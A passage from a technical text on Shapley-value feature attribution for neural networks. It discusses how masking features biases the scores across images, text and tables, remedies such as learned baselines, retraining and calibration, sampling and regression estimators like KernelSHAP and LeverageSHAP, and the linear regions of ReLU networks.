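In a real network the conditional expectation is unknown, so we cannot compute the two brackets. Critics of masking often object that a fall in the output could come from either the missing information or the unfamiliar input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this objection too weak. They argue that for one trained network the cause is unambiguous, because replacing the features changed the output. A different network, trained on such inputs, might have responded differently.

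Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data, and masking can violate that expectation. They imagine training BERT, a language model, to classify single words as positive or negative, and then explaining its predictions by replacing the word with a special mask token. Every explanation then depends on the output for the mask token, which never appears in the sentiment data. That output comes largely from the random starting weights and from settings such as the strength of regularisation. Two developers with the same data could get different scores because they started from different random numbers. This argument is better than the first because no user wants the scores to reflect random starting weights or training settings.

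### Masks for images

A convolutional network slides small filters over a complete grid of pixels, so any pixels removed from an image have to be replaced. Every replacement either adds something new or keeps some of the original. Black patches add dark shapes with sharp edges. They also change nothing where the image is already black, as in parts of many brain scans, so those areas score zero under a black baseline. Patches in the average colour add grey shapes and edges. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps the coarse colours and outlines. A generative model can fill the gap with something plausible, but that may be what the user wanted to remove, such as a snout on a dog whose face is otherwise visible.

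The best-known measurements come from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022), which compared a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a vision transformer of similar size, ViT-S. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, here 16 pixels square, and turns each patch into a token that also encodes its position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so one can drop a patch's token without filling in the patch or changing the other tokens.

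Jain and colleagues removed more and more patches from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They blackened the patches for the ResNet and dropped the corresponding tokens for the transformer. On whole images, both networks spread their predictions about evenly over the classes. With half the patches removed at random, the transformer's predictions stayed evenly spread, but the ResNet's became concentrated in a few classes such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a picture covered in black squares slightly resembles.

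The ResNet also changed its predictions quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first, so losing important content cannot be the main reason for the changes. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones. The transformer's new predictions stayed close in meaning, for example sea slug instead of flatworm.

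This comparison changes both the network and the way of removing patches. In a side experiment that blackened patches for both networks, the transformer still showed far less bias than the ResNet, and dropping tokens reduced its bias further. Some of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer itself rather than from dropping tokens. For the ResNet, average and random colours were about as bad as black. Blurring caused less bias, probably partly because it removed less information: Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the subjects of completely blurred photographs.

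To test how this affects explanations, they used LIME, which is not a Shapley method but relies on the same kind of hybrid. They explained each ResNet prediction with eight different mask colours and compared the top-ranked patches. The lists for two colours agreed hardly more than random lists would. The transformer's lists agreed perfectly, but only because dropping a token involves no colour, so their agreement doesn't show whether they were right.

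Both networks are small by current standards and were trained on images varied only by cropping and flipping, so the size of these effects may be different in newer models. But the same kind of bias still appears in recent medical classifiers, as the 2026 results below show.

### Learning a value for absence

A baseline can be something other than black or the average. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, choose it by an explicit criterion based on interactions, the amounts that a group of features produces only when all its members are present. Shapley values can be built from these interactions. They argue that masking a feature should remove every interaction that involves it and create no new ones. Blurring a bird's forehead fails the first condition, because the blurred forehead still partly supports the pattern of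 forehead, eyes and beak. Blackening all three can fail the second, because the black patches may form a line that the network responds to.

They tested common masks on 20 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 20 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. They divided each image into an 8 × 8 grid and masked random cells. Then they added up the absolute values of all interactions in the masked image, subtracted the total that white noise produces, and divided by the total for the original image. A low ratio means the mask removed most of the original interactions and added few new ones.

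| Mask | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| zeros | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| feature averages | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| draws from a conditional distribution | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Digits masked with zeros had more interaction than whole digits. Among the conventional masks, averages were the best on digits and the worst on photographs, so a user cannot adopt one filling for all images. The learned baseline's lead is less informative, because training the baseline reduces much the same quantity that the ratio measures.

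The learning method searches for the baseline b that minimises the interactions among small groups of features, summed over many inputs:

$$\min_b \sum_x \sum_{|S| \le k} |I_S(x \mid b)|$$

Here I_S(x | b) is the interaction of group S at input x when masked features take their values from b, and k is the largest group size included. Small groups are penalised because a wrong baseline splits one joint effect into several, some of them belonging to smaller groups. Ren and colleagues give the example w·(x_p − 2)·(x_q − 3) at the input (3, 4), where the output is w. With the baseline (2, 3), the only interaction is a joint one of w, and each feature scores w/2. With the baseline (1, 1), the output starts at 2w, and the interactions are −4w for x_p alone, −3w for x_q alone and 6w for the pair, so x_p scores −w and x_q scores 0.

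The sum over many inputs is essential because, for a single input, setting the baseline equal to that input would remove every interaction and make all the scores zero.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on 100 generated formulas whose correct baselines they could work out. It found 98 to 99% of the baseline values, and 87 to 92% on a set of formulas from an earlier study. In a further test on formulas made of sums, differences and products, the learned baselines gave the correct Shapley value for every variable, while zeros did so for 83% of variables and averages for 73%. However, these answers are correct only if the right baseline is the one with the simplest set of interactions. Someone comparing a loan applicant with an average customer has a different idea of absence, and for that purpose the average is the right baseline by definition.

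Learned baselines do not change the network's weights, so the scores still describe the original network, relative to a baseline that an algorithm chose. The hybrids can be as unrealistic as before. Ren and colleagues accept this, arguing that a value that looks odd to a person does not necessarily cause an odd response in the network. The main drawback is computing time.

### Masks for text and for tables

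Hase and colleagues compare five ways of removing a word or token, and each introduces its own artifacts, even though words seem easier to remove than pixels because one can simply delete them.

| Mask | What the network receives | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| deletion | a shorter text | later words move up, and the rest may form a different sentence |
| zero embedding | the token's place, with zeros for the numbers that represent it | a representation that no real word has |
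| mask token | a special token in the word's place | a symbol that may be absent from the task's training data |
| attention mask | all the tokens, with no attention paid to the hidden ones | a gap in the sequence of positions |
| marginalising | several versions with other words filled in, whose outputs are averaged | words chosen by another model |

Deleting a word can produce a realistic input that is still not a sensible comparison. Removing "not" from "the film was not good" leaves an ordinary English sentence with the opposite meaning. The network's output for that sentence is trustworthy, but it is a poor guide to what the network would output if it lacked information about "not".

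*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deletion, the mask token and attention masking. This makes the results depend less on any one mask, but averaging would not remove a reaction that the network has to all three.

Models that combine text with video raise a further problem because the two kinds of input need different masks. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) set masked video frames to zero and replace masked words with blank space. They found that a frame typically gets a much smaller score than a word. When VideoLLaMA3 answered questions about first-person videos, the average frame had 14% of the per-feature total, compared with 40% for the average word of the question and 46% for the average word of the answer options. They conclude that such models underuse video. That may be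 true, but the scores also depend on the masks, and a blank frame may disturb the network less than a missing word does.

Masked values in tables are usually replaced with averages or with values from other rows. Some people now write each row as text for a language model, where neither replacement is quite natural. Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026), in *TabSHAP*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on rows written as fields, such as "age:50 workclass:private". Masking tokens separately can remove the first digit of the age 50, so that the model responds to an impossible age of 0. TabSHAP removes the whole field, including its name, without a placeholder and keeps the surrounding instructions fixed.

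The shortened prompt is well formed but still unusual for a model whose training rows normally list every field. As with every other mask, the remaining fields also carry information about the missing one. Chaudhary and colleagues tried the method on census incomes, with 14 features, and on heart disease, with 13. Their scores are only loosely Shapley values. They come from a sample of at most 800 coalitions, without the Shapley weights, and measure how much the model's output probabilities change regardless of direction, so they don't show whether a field raised or lowered the prediction. The method then rescales the scores to sum to one after shifting them so that the lowest is zero, which makes the lowest-ranked field appear to have no influence even if it has some.

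### Training with masks

If masked inputs fall outside the training distribution, one remedy is to train the network on them. Hase and colleagues add a masked copy of each text to the training batch, with the same label. The copy keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens. They found that this made masked inputs much less out-of-distribution for the network than any choice of mask did on its own. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text datasets.

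Jain and colleagues did the same for images by removing half the patches during training. The retrained ResNet could lose many more patches before its predictions changed. Retraining hardly changed the transformer, which suggests that the original already handled dropped tokens well.

The scores from a mask-trained network describe the network that makes the decisions if the developer puts that same network into use. If the developer trains it only to produce explanations, the scores describe the retrained network rather than the original, and Jain and colleagues warn that a result from a retrained model may not hold for the original.

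A surrogate is a second network that learns to predict the original's output from a partly hidden input. Training it doesn't change the original or reduce its accuracy. But the surrogate learns only from the original's outputs on real data, and these are the same for f and g in the example at the start of this section. If (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common, an ideal surrogate for either model outputs 1 when both features are hidden and 2 when it receives either feature of (1, 1). Each feature of (1, 1) then gets a score of 0.5 under both models. The scores for f and g no longer contradict each other, but they also no longer show that g doesn't use x1.

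Training a network on masked inputs also makes its scores reflect the data more, since the network learns to predict the label from whatever is visible. An experiment by Frye and colleagues shows how closely such scores can follow the data. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD based on their use of ten other drugs, and computed conditional scores for its accuracy. Then they trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of features and computed Shapley values from their accuracies. The two sets of scores agreed, although one was meant to explain a single fixed model and the other came from a different model for each subset.

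Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that such scores can mislead because they depend too heavily on the data distribution. They agree that scores should not depend on the model's behaviour outside the data, and propose a version of the marginal approach that evaluates the model only on the data manifold. The case of f and g suggests that this restriction can hide which inputs a model uses, since excluding the hybrids (1, 0) and (0, 1) leaves no output that could show which of the two it relies on.

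### Filling in with a generative model

Generative in-filling uses a second model, the generator, to fill in the masked features, then runs the original network on the completed inputs. The scores describe the original network's outputs, but they also depend on the values the generator fills in. With a perfect generator, the scores in the two-feature example are again 0.5 and 0.5, because the generator always fills in x2 = 1 when x1 = 1 is visible. An imperfect generator brings back unrealistic inputs, which are harder to notice than a black square. Frye and colleagues say the advantage over a surrogate is flexible access to the filled-in data.

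Some evidence that bad filling harms Shapley estimates comes from a related problem, in which values are missing from the data because different sites record different variables. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) reports that filling in such values before computing Shapley values biases the scores by an amount that varies with the coalition. The mean squared error was up to 3.1 times that of methods that fill in nothing, and the bias persisted across all the standard filling methods compared. In deliberate masking, the true value is known and only hidden, but the filling step can go wrong in the same way.

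### Correcting the output

All these remedies require a second model or new training. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the network unchanged and correct its outputs. They start with the example of a vision transformer that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. Masking irrelevant parts of the scan changes its prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

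They measure this missingness bias by counting predictions. Let p_c be the share of complete inputs that the network assigns to class c, and q_c the share of masked inputs. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

The bias is zero if masking does not change the share of scans a classifier assigns to each class. If the classifier labels half of complete scans "healthy" and half "tumour", but labels 90% of masked scans "healthy", the bias is 0.37.

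The measure is easy to compute, but it misses some errors and counts some correct behaviour as bias. A network that mislabels equal numbers of healthy and diseased scans keeps its class shares, so its measured bias is zero. If 60% of patients are healthy and the whole scan is hidden, the best guess is always "healthy", yet this gives a bias of 0.51. Like the masked outputs, the measure therefore combines the effect of lost information with the network's reaction to the mask.

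The correction, called MCal, works on the network's logits, the raw class scores z that it later turns into probabilities. It replaces them with

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where W is a square matrix and b a list of constants. For four classes, that makes only 20 numbers to fit. Sridhar and colleagues choose them so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches, as closely as possible, the class that the network predicts for the complete input. This fitting problem is convex, which means that it has no false optima in which the search could get stuck. Because the bias depends on how much is masked, they recommend a separate correction for each level of masking, and for images they fit one for every sixteenth of the input.

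They tested the method on eight medical datasets: three image datasets with a vision transformer, two sets of exam questions with the language model Llama 3.1, and three tabular datasets with XGBoost, a tree-based model. For the images, the reported biases include 0.17 without correction, 0.097 with patches in the average colour, and 0.0088 with calibration. Retraining on masked images gave a bias between 0.0007 and 0.027, depending on the dataset. On the exam questions, retraining still left a bias of 0.15 to 0.17. Calibration often reduced bias more than retraining did, and accuracy on complete inputs did not fall.

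Built-in ways of handling missing features did less well. Hiding patches from a vision transformer's attention still left a bias of 0.15 on one of the image datasets, so a remedy similar to the one that worked for Jain and colleagues on photographs looks much weaker on medical scans. XGBoost's own handling of missing values made the bias worse on two of the tabular datasets.

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial feature of the outputs rather than a deep flaw in what the network has learned. Their results support this only in part. A single correction for all levels of masking typically did worse than retraining, so fitting many corrections, each for a narrow task, may account for much of the success. A linear map of the logits also cannot restore information that never reached them. The experiments do show that a good deal of the shift in class shares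 is regular enough to undo with little computation.

They also report better explanations. On the brain scans, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest preserved the prediction better after calibration than before. But they tested the calibrated model's rankings on the calibrated model itself, so part of the improvement may come from how that model handles masked scans rather than from better rankings.

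The network inside the calibrated model is unchanged, but the scores describe the network and its correction together. They describe the original network accurately only to the extent that the correction removes the reaction to the mask and nothing else. Using a different correction for each masking level complicates Shapley values in particular. A marginal contribution compares two coalitions that differ by one feature, so they also differ in how much is masked. If the two coalitions fall in different masking levels, their outputs pass through different corrections, and part of the feature's score comes from the change in correction.

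## Estimating Shapley values by sampling, regression and learned explainers

Calculating Shapley values exactly is rarely practical. With 20 features and 100 background rows, one exact explanation needs 100 runs of the network for each of the 2^20 coalitions, or about 105 million runs. At 10,000 runs a second, that takes almost three hours. Every extra feature doubles the time, so 30 features would take about four months.

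Most users therefore estimate the scores from a small sample of coalitions. An estimate can be wrong for three reasons, which the neuron from the running example and the copied-feature model illustrate.

| Source of error | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| too few coalitions | with baseline (0, 0), a single random order gives x1 a score of 1 or 2 instead of 1.5 | more coalitions |
| too few background points | if (0, 0) and (1, 0) are equally common in the data, both scores at (1, 1) are 0.75, but a background with only (0, 0) gives 1.5 and 0.5 | more background rows |
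| a value function that asks the wrong question | a developer wants to know which inputs f = x1 uses, but the conditional rule gives the unused copy x2 a score of 0.25 | a different value function |

More computation doesn't help with the last of these, because 0.25 is already the exact score under that rule. Researchers who study estimators mostly take the value function as given and ask how many of its values a method needs.

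### Why exact calculation is hard

Linear models and decision trees have shortcuts that make exact Shapley values fast to compute even when there are many coalitions. For neural networks in general, *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Van den Broeck and colleagues that computing exact scores is #P-hard, and refers to work by Arenas and colleagues on the same difficulty. #P is a class of counting problems, such as counting how many true-or-false assignments satisfy a logical formula. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P, and almost nobody expects such a method to exist.

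The difficulty arises because a network can encode a logical formula. When a and b are 0 or 1, the neuron max(0, a + b − 1) computes AND, and 1 − a computes NOT. With enough such neurons, a network can output g = 1 if its inputs satisfy a given formula and g = 0 otherwise. We then add an input z and make the network output max(0, g + z − 1). We explain the all-ones input, using all zeros as the baseline. Adding z to a coalition raises the output from 0 to 1 if the coalition satisfies the formula, and otherwise changes nothing. The Shapley value of z is therefore a weighted count of the satisfying assignments, and it is zero only if there are none.

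Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, note that estimating Shapley values to within a fixed percentage is NP-hard. The standard example of an NP-hard problem is deciding whether a formula has any satisfying assignment. An estimate within 50% of the true score would be enough to decide this, because such an estimate is zero only when the true score is zero.

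These results concern the worst case over all networks, so some networks may still have scores that are quick to compute, as Boetius and colleagues point out. The results also don't rule out estimates with a small absolute error. If only one assignment in a billion satisfies the formula, the score of z is usually tiny, and an estimate of zero is good enough for most purposes.

### Permutation sampling

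The most direct estimator follows the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orders of arrival:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Start with every feature absent and record v(∅).
3. Add the features one at a time in that order. After each addition, record the new value and credit the change to the feature just added.
4. Repeat this for m random orders, and average each feature's credits.

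Every order is equally likely, so a feature's expected credit is its Shapley value. The estimate is therefore unbiased, or right on average, though any single estimate may be too high or too low. The credits from even a single order add up to the correct total, so checking the total doesn't show how accurate the estimate is.

The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders sampled, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many orders. For the neuron in the running example with baseline (0, 0), each random order gives x1 a credit of 1 or 2 with equal probability. The typical error in its estimated credit is therefore 0.5/√m after m orders, which is 0.05 after 100 orders and 0.005 after 10,000.

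Under the marginal rule, one can also draw a new background row for each order, and the estimate remains unbiased. With 20 features, each order then takes 20 runs, so 1,000 orders take 20,000 runs. Averaging over 100 rows for every coalition would take 105 million.

Drawing a new background row for each random order also divides the computing between the two sources of sampling error, the choice of rows and the choice of orders. Suppose again that (0, 0) and (1, 0) are equally common in the data, so that x1's true score at (1, 1) is 0.75. Each background row gives x1 a score of either 1.5 or 0. If we pick 100 rows at random and evaluate every coalition on them, which takes 300 runs, x1's typical error is 0.075, a tenth of its score, and all of it comes from the choice of rows. If we use the 300 runs on 150 random orders with a new row each time, the typical error is 0.068. The gain is small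 with two features but very large with 20, where evaluating every coalition uses up nearly all the computing.

### KernelSHAP

In permutation sampling, each value of v contributes to at most two scores: that of the feature just added and that of the next one. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses each value for all the scores at once. It relies on a theorem that Charnes and colleagues published in 1988, by which the Shapley values are the solution of a weighted regression:

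$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{0<|S|<n} w(S)\,\Bigl[v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

subject to the constraint that the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅). In other words, one predicts the value of each coalition by adding up the scores of its members, and chooses the scores that make the weighted squared errors as small as possible. For the empty and full coalitions, the weight formula divides by zero. They therefore act as if they had infinite weight, and the constraint makes the predictions for them exact.

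For the running neuron with baseline (0, 0), the only coalitions left in the sum are {1} and {2}, each with weight 1/2. We minimise (1 − φ1)² + (0 − φ2)² subject to φ1 + φ2 = 2. The solution is φ1 = 1.5 and φ2 = 0.5, as before.

The weights are much larger for very small and very large coalitions than for those in between. With 20 features, a coalition of one feature has almost 50,000 times the weight of a coalition of ten. KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to these weights, evaluates v for each and solves the regression on the sample. If v is additive, a sample just large enough to determine the scores recovers them exactly. The estimate gets worse as interactions between features get stronger.

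With 200 sampled coalitions and 100 background rows, explaining 20 features takes about 20,000 model runs. Using 2,000 coalitions takes ten times as many runs but doesn't change the error from using only 100 background rows.

### Bias and variance

Unlike permutation sampling, KernelSHAP is generally biased. The sampled coalitions determine both the values to be fitted and the matrix by which the regression divides, and the average of a ratio usually differs from the ratio of the averages. The estimate is exact once the sample includes every coalition. Covert and Lee devised an unbiased version in 2021 and worked out its variance in large samples. According to Musco and Witter, Covert and Lee found that this version performed worse than the original.

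The running neuron shows why removing the bias can be expensive. Suppose that its output were 10 higher for every input, which would not change any Shapley value. Then v({1}) = 11, v({2}) = 10, and the amount to divide is still 2. The score of x1 is half of that amount plus half the difference between the two values, which is 1 + (11 − 10)/2 = 1.5. An unbiased estimator can pick one of the two coalitions at random and replace half the difference with either +11 or −10. Its estimates are then 12 and −9, which average 1.5 but are useless individually. KernelSHAP first subtracts v(∅) and then fits the scores, so from a single coalition it gives either 1 or 2. (With only two features its bias happens to be zero.)

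Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) describe the same difference in general terms in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*. The variance of the unbiased method depends on v(S)², while the accuracy of KernelSHAP depends on how well a linear function fits v. For most networks, the error of the linear fit is probably much smaller than v(S)², so a little bias is worth accepting.

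### Paired sampling

The most useful improvement to KernelSHAP is to evaluate every sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. For the neuron in the running example, {1} and {2} are complements, so a single pair gives the exact scores. In tests by Musco and Witter, pairing reduced the error of their own estimator by a factor of roughly four or more. KernelSHAP's bias comes from the sampled regression and exists even without pairing, although Sarpong and Commey describe the unbiased version as a correction for bias caused by paired sampling.

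Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing works so well. One can split any value function into an even part, which has the same value for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite values for them:

$$v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(\bar S)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(\bar S)}{2}$$

The even part has no effect on the Shapley values. If S is a coalition without feature i, and T contains every feature outside S except i, then adding i to S changes the even part by exactly the opposite amount to adding i to T. The Shapley formula gives both changes the same weight, so they cancel. Paired sampling separates the even and odd parts in the regression, so the even part stops adding noise to the scores.

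*PolySHAP* (2026) proves that KernelSHAP with pairing gives the same scores as a larger regression with a term for every pair of features. If a network's interactions involve at most two features each, paired KernelSHAP can therefore recover the scores exactly from a sample, without estimating the interactions.

Pairing can also make estimates worse, because it halves the number of coalitions drawn independently. Li, Yu and Low (2026) prove in *Adalina* that, for unbiased estimators, pairing reduces the average squared error if v(S) times v(S̄) is positive on average. Pairing therefore helps when v is a class probability, which is never negative. A raw class score can have either sign, so the product may be negative on average, and pairing can then increase the error.

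### LeverageSHAP and TreeMSR

Musco and Witter's LeverageSHAP keeps KernelSHAP's regression but samples coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores. A data point's leverage score measures how much the regression solution depends on that point. Musco and Witter proved that a coalition's leverage score is 1 divided by the number of coalitions of its size. With n features, LeverageSHAP can therefore draw a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability and then draw a random coalition of that size. With 20 features, KernelSHAP draws 30% of its sample from coalitions of size 1 or 19, while LeverageSHAP draws 11%. The regression corrects for the different sampling probabilities, so it still estimates the Shapley values.

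The number of evaluations that LeverageSHAP needs for a given quality of fit grows only slightly faster than the number of features. If that fit is within a factor 1 + ε of the best possible, the estimated scores satisfy

$$\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

where γ measures how badly the best additive fit fails to match the value function. Strong interactions make γ large and the guarantee weak, and Musco and Witter found that the actual errors of regression methods also grew with γ.

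The tests of LeverageSHAP used eight datasets and ten evaluations per feature. On Communities, the dataset with the largest errors, the average squared error relative to the squared size of the scores was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version in the SHAP software and 0.014 for LeverageSHAP. Taking square roots gives errors of about 34%, 15% and 12% of the size of the scores. Across the datasets, LeverageSHAP had about half the error of the optimised version. The explained models were tree ensembles, chosen because their exact scores are quick to compute.

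Witter and colleagues go further by replacing the linear fit with a more flexible one. Their method, TreeMSR, fits a set of decision trees g to the sampled values of v, computes the exact Shapley values of g, and estimates by sampling only what the trees missed. Additivity guarantees that this gives the right total:

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(g) + \phi_i(v - g)$$

In the example where the unbiased estimates were 12 and −9, suppose g predicts 10, plus 1.5 if x1 is present and 0.5 if x2 is present. Its predictions are off by only 0.5 on each single-feature coalition, and the corrected estimates for x1 are 1 and 2. To keep the method unbiased, Witter and colleagues divide the sample into ten parts and compute the errors on each part using trees fitted to the other nine.

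With 40 evaluations per feature, TreeMSR's average squared error was 11 times lower than permutation sampling's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than LeverageSHAP's. These averages depend partly on which models were tested. Witter and colleagues explained neural networks only on datasets with fewer than 30 features. On datasets with more features, they explained random forests, which trees are likely to approximate well. Results also varied among the datasets with fewer features. TreeMSR's error was about a thirtieth of LeverageSHAP's on census incomes but 50% higher on house prices, where both errors were negligible. With few evaluations, the trees fit poorly and KernelSHAP was more accurate.

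### Estimators from 2026

Fumagalli and colleagues used their result about even and odd parts to build an estimator, OddSHAP. It fits trees to the sampled values, uses them to find the strongest interactions in the odd part, and adds those interactions to the KernelSHAP regression. Their tests included two neural networks with few enough features to calculate exact scores: a vision transformer that classifies photographs divided into 16 patches, and DistilBERT, a language model that classifies film reviews of 14 tokens. Each estimator could evaluate about 100 coalitions per feature, which is 3% of all coalitions for the images and 9% for the texts. Both tests used fixed baselines, so the errors in the table come only from leaving out coalitions.

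| Estimator | Squared error, images (× 0.00001) | Squared error, texts (× 0.00001) |
|---|---|---|
| permutation sampling | 12 | 62 |
| LeverageSHAP | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| regression-adjusted sampling with trees | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| OddSHAP | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| a fixed design that ignores interactions of five or more features | 53 | 160 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight test problems, but the older regression-adjusted method was slightly better on both neural networks. The design in the bottom row was among the best methods on most of the tree models but worse than permutation sampling on both networks. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that interactions among five or more features are mostly negligible in trees but not in deep networks. An estimator's accuracy on tree models therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on networks.

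Memory also becomes a problem when inputs have very many features. A regression on 50,000 pixels needs a matrix with 2.5 billion entries. Li and colleagues' estimator, Adalina, stores only a few numbers per feature. While it samples, it fits a simple function whose Shapley values are all zero and subtracts it from v, which reduces the variance of its estimates without changing the Shapley values.

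They also give an explicit bound on the number of evaluations the basic version of their method needs. For 20 features and outputs between −1 and 1, about 182,000 evaluations are enough for a 95% chance that the whole list of scores is within a distance of 0.1 of the true scores. For 200 features, about 2.5 million are enough, compared with 2^200 coalitions. The bound covers the worst possible value function, and real networks probably need far fewer.

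A user needs to know the error of one particular explanation. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes a version of KernelSHAP that never draws the same coalition twice, so it can use survey-sampling methods to estimate the variance of each score. It is about as accurate as an existing improved version, so its main advantage is the error bars. They cover only the error from leaving out coalitions, because the method keeps the estimate of each v(S) fixed. A score with a narrow error bar can therefore still change a great deal with a different background sample.

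### Learned explainers

All these estimators start again for every new input. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead trains a second network, the explainer, to take an input x and output all n scores at once. Its loss is KernelSHAP's regression error averaged over inputs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\bigl(v_x(S) - v_x(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\Phi_i(x;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

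Here Φ_i(x; θ) is the score that the explainer with weights θ gives feature i, and the coalitions S are drawn with KernelSHAP's probabilities. *InstaSHAP* describes KernelSHAP as fitting an additive model at a single input and FastSHAP as fitting one over the whole input space.

A training step needs only an input, a random coalition and the value of v for that coalition. Nobody has to calculate a Shapley value to train the explainer, because for each input the scores that minimise the loss are the Shapley values. To give the scores the right sum, FastSHAP divides any remaining difference equally among the features:

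$$\Phi_i \;\leftarrow\; \Phi_i + \frac{1}{n}\Bigl[v(N) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_j \Phi_j\Bigr]$$

This correction can hide a bad explanation. If an explainer outputs 0.4 for both features of the running neuron at (1, 1), the correction adds 0.6 to each. The scores become 1 and 1, which correctly sum to 2 but are still wrong.

A sampling method's estimates get closer to the exact Shapley values the longer it runs on an input. Extra time doesn't improve a trained explainer's answer, so making it more accurate requires more training or a larger network. The explainer can also be wrong on inputs unlike its training data, and its output doesn't show when this happens. If the developer changes the explained network, the explainer is out of date.

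FastSHAP also needs the same features in every input. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) addresses this restriction for neural operators, networks that physicists and engineers use to predict, for example, how a fluid flows. A neural operator accepts measurements on any grid of points, but halving the spacing of points along a line doubles the number of features in an ordinary Shapley attribution and changes every score. OperatorSHAP outputs a density over space instead of a list of scores, and the score of a region is the total density inside it. Stiller and colleagues train it with FastSHAP's loss on grids of several sizes.

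They compared it with sampling methods that could run the explained network twice per grid point, or 1,024 times in total if that was more. The table gives the median correlation with reference scores for the Burgers equation, a simple model of a moving fluid. The reference scores are estimates from 300,000 runs each.

| Grid points | KernelSHAP | Regression-adjusted sampling | OperatorSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
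| 64 | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| 256 | 0.946 | 0.596 | 0.985 |
| 1,024 | 0.050 | 0.240 | 0.900 |

KernelSHAP had about half of OperatorSHAP's error on the smallest grid. It failed on the largest, since two runs per feature are barely enough to determine the regression. Stiller and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling methods could become arbitrarily accurate with enough runs, so the comparison is about speed more than attainable accuracy. Integrated gradients, a method that uses the network's derivatives, did slightly better than OperatorSHAP on all three grids, but it gave no useful scores when the output was a yes-or-no decision.

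Once trained, OperatorSHAP runs the explainer once and the explained network twice for each explanation. Counting training, it takes less compute than the sampling methods after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the problem and the method it replaces. Stiller and colleagues say that few people outside industry need that many explanations of an unchanged model. For someone who wants to examine a few hundred predictions, sampling takes less compute and allows more accuracy where it matters.

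Training an explainer on more data doesn't fix a poor value function either. Stiller and colleagues mostly used zero as the baseline and found that on some problems this created physically implausible inputs that disrupted the explained network's predictions. An explainer trained on those predictions learns the Shapley values they imply, and better training only makes it reproduce those values more accurately.

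## The linear regions of a ReLU network and the scores they produce

The sampling estimators use only a network's outputs. If we have a ReLU network's weights, we can also write down the function that produces those outputs. The function consists of linear pieces. Shapley values are easy to calculate for a linear model but much harder for the whole network, because the hybrid inputs used for one explanation usually fall on several pieces.

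### From an activation pattern to a linear function

A ReLU neuron is on if its total is positive and off otherwise. Once we know which neurons are on, we can replace each ReLU with multiplication by 1 or 0. Take a network with two hidden layers, with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and constants b₁ and b₂, followed by an output layer with weights W₃ and constant b₃. For an input x, let D₁ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of the first layer that is on and a 0 for each that is off, and define D₂ in the same way for the second layer. The network then calculates

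$$h_1 = D_1(W_1x + b_1), \qquad h_2 = D_2(W_2h_1 + b_2), \qquad f(x) = W_3h_2 + b_3$$

and multiplying this out gives

$$f(x) = W_x\,x + b_x, \qquad W_x = W_3D_2W_2D_1W_1, \qquad b_x = W_3D_2W_2D_1b_1 + W_3D_2b_2 + b_3$$

Each further layer adds another pair of factors. W_x and b_x depend on x only through the activation pattern, the list of which neurons are on and off. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. Within the region, each neuron's state is equivalent to one linear inequality in x, so the region is a convex polytope, which means it has flat sides and contains the straight line between any two of its points. It may extend to infinity.

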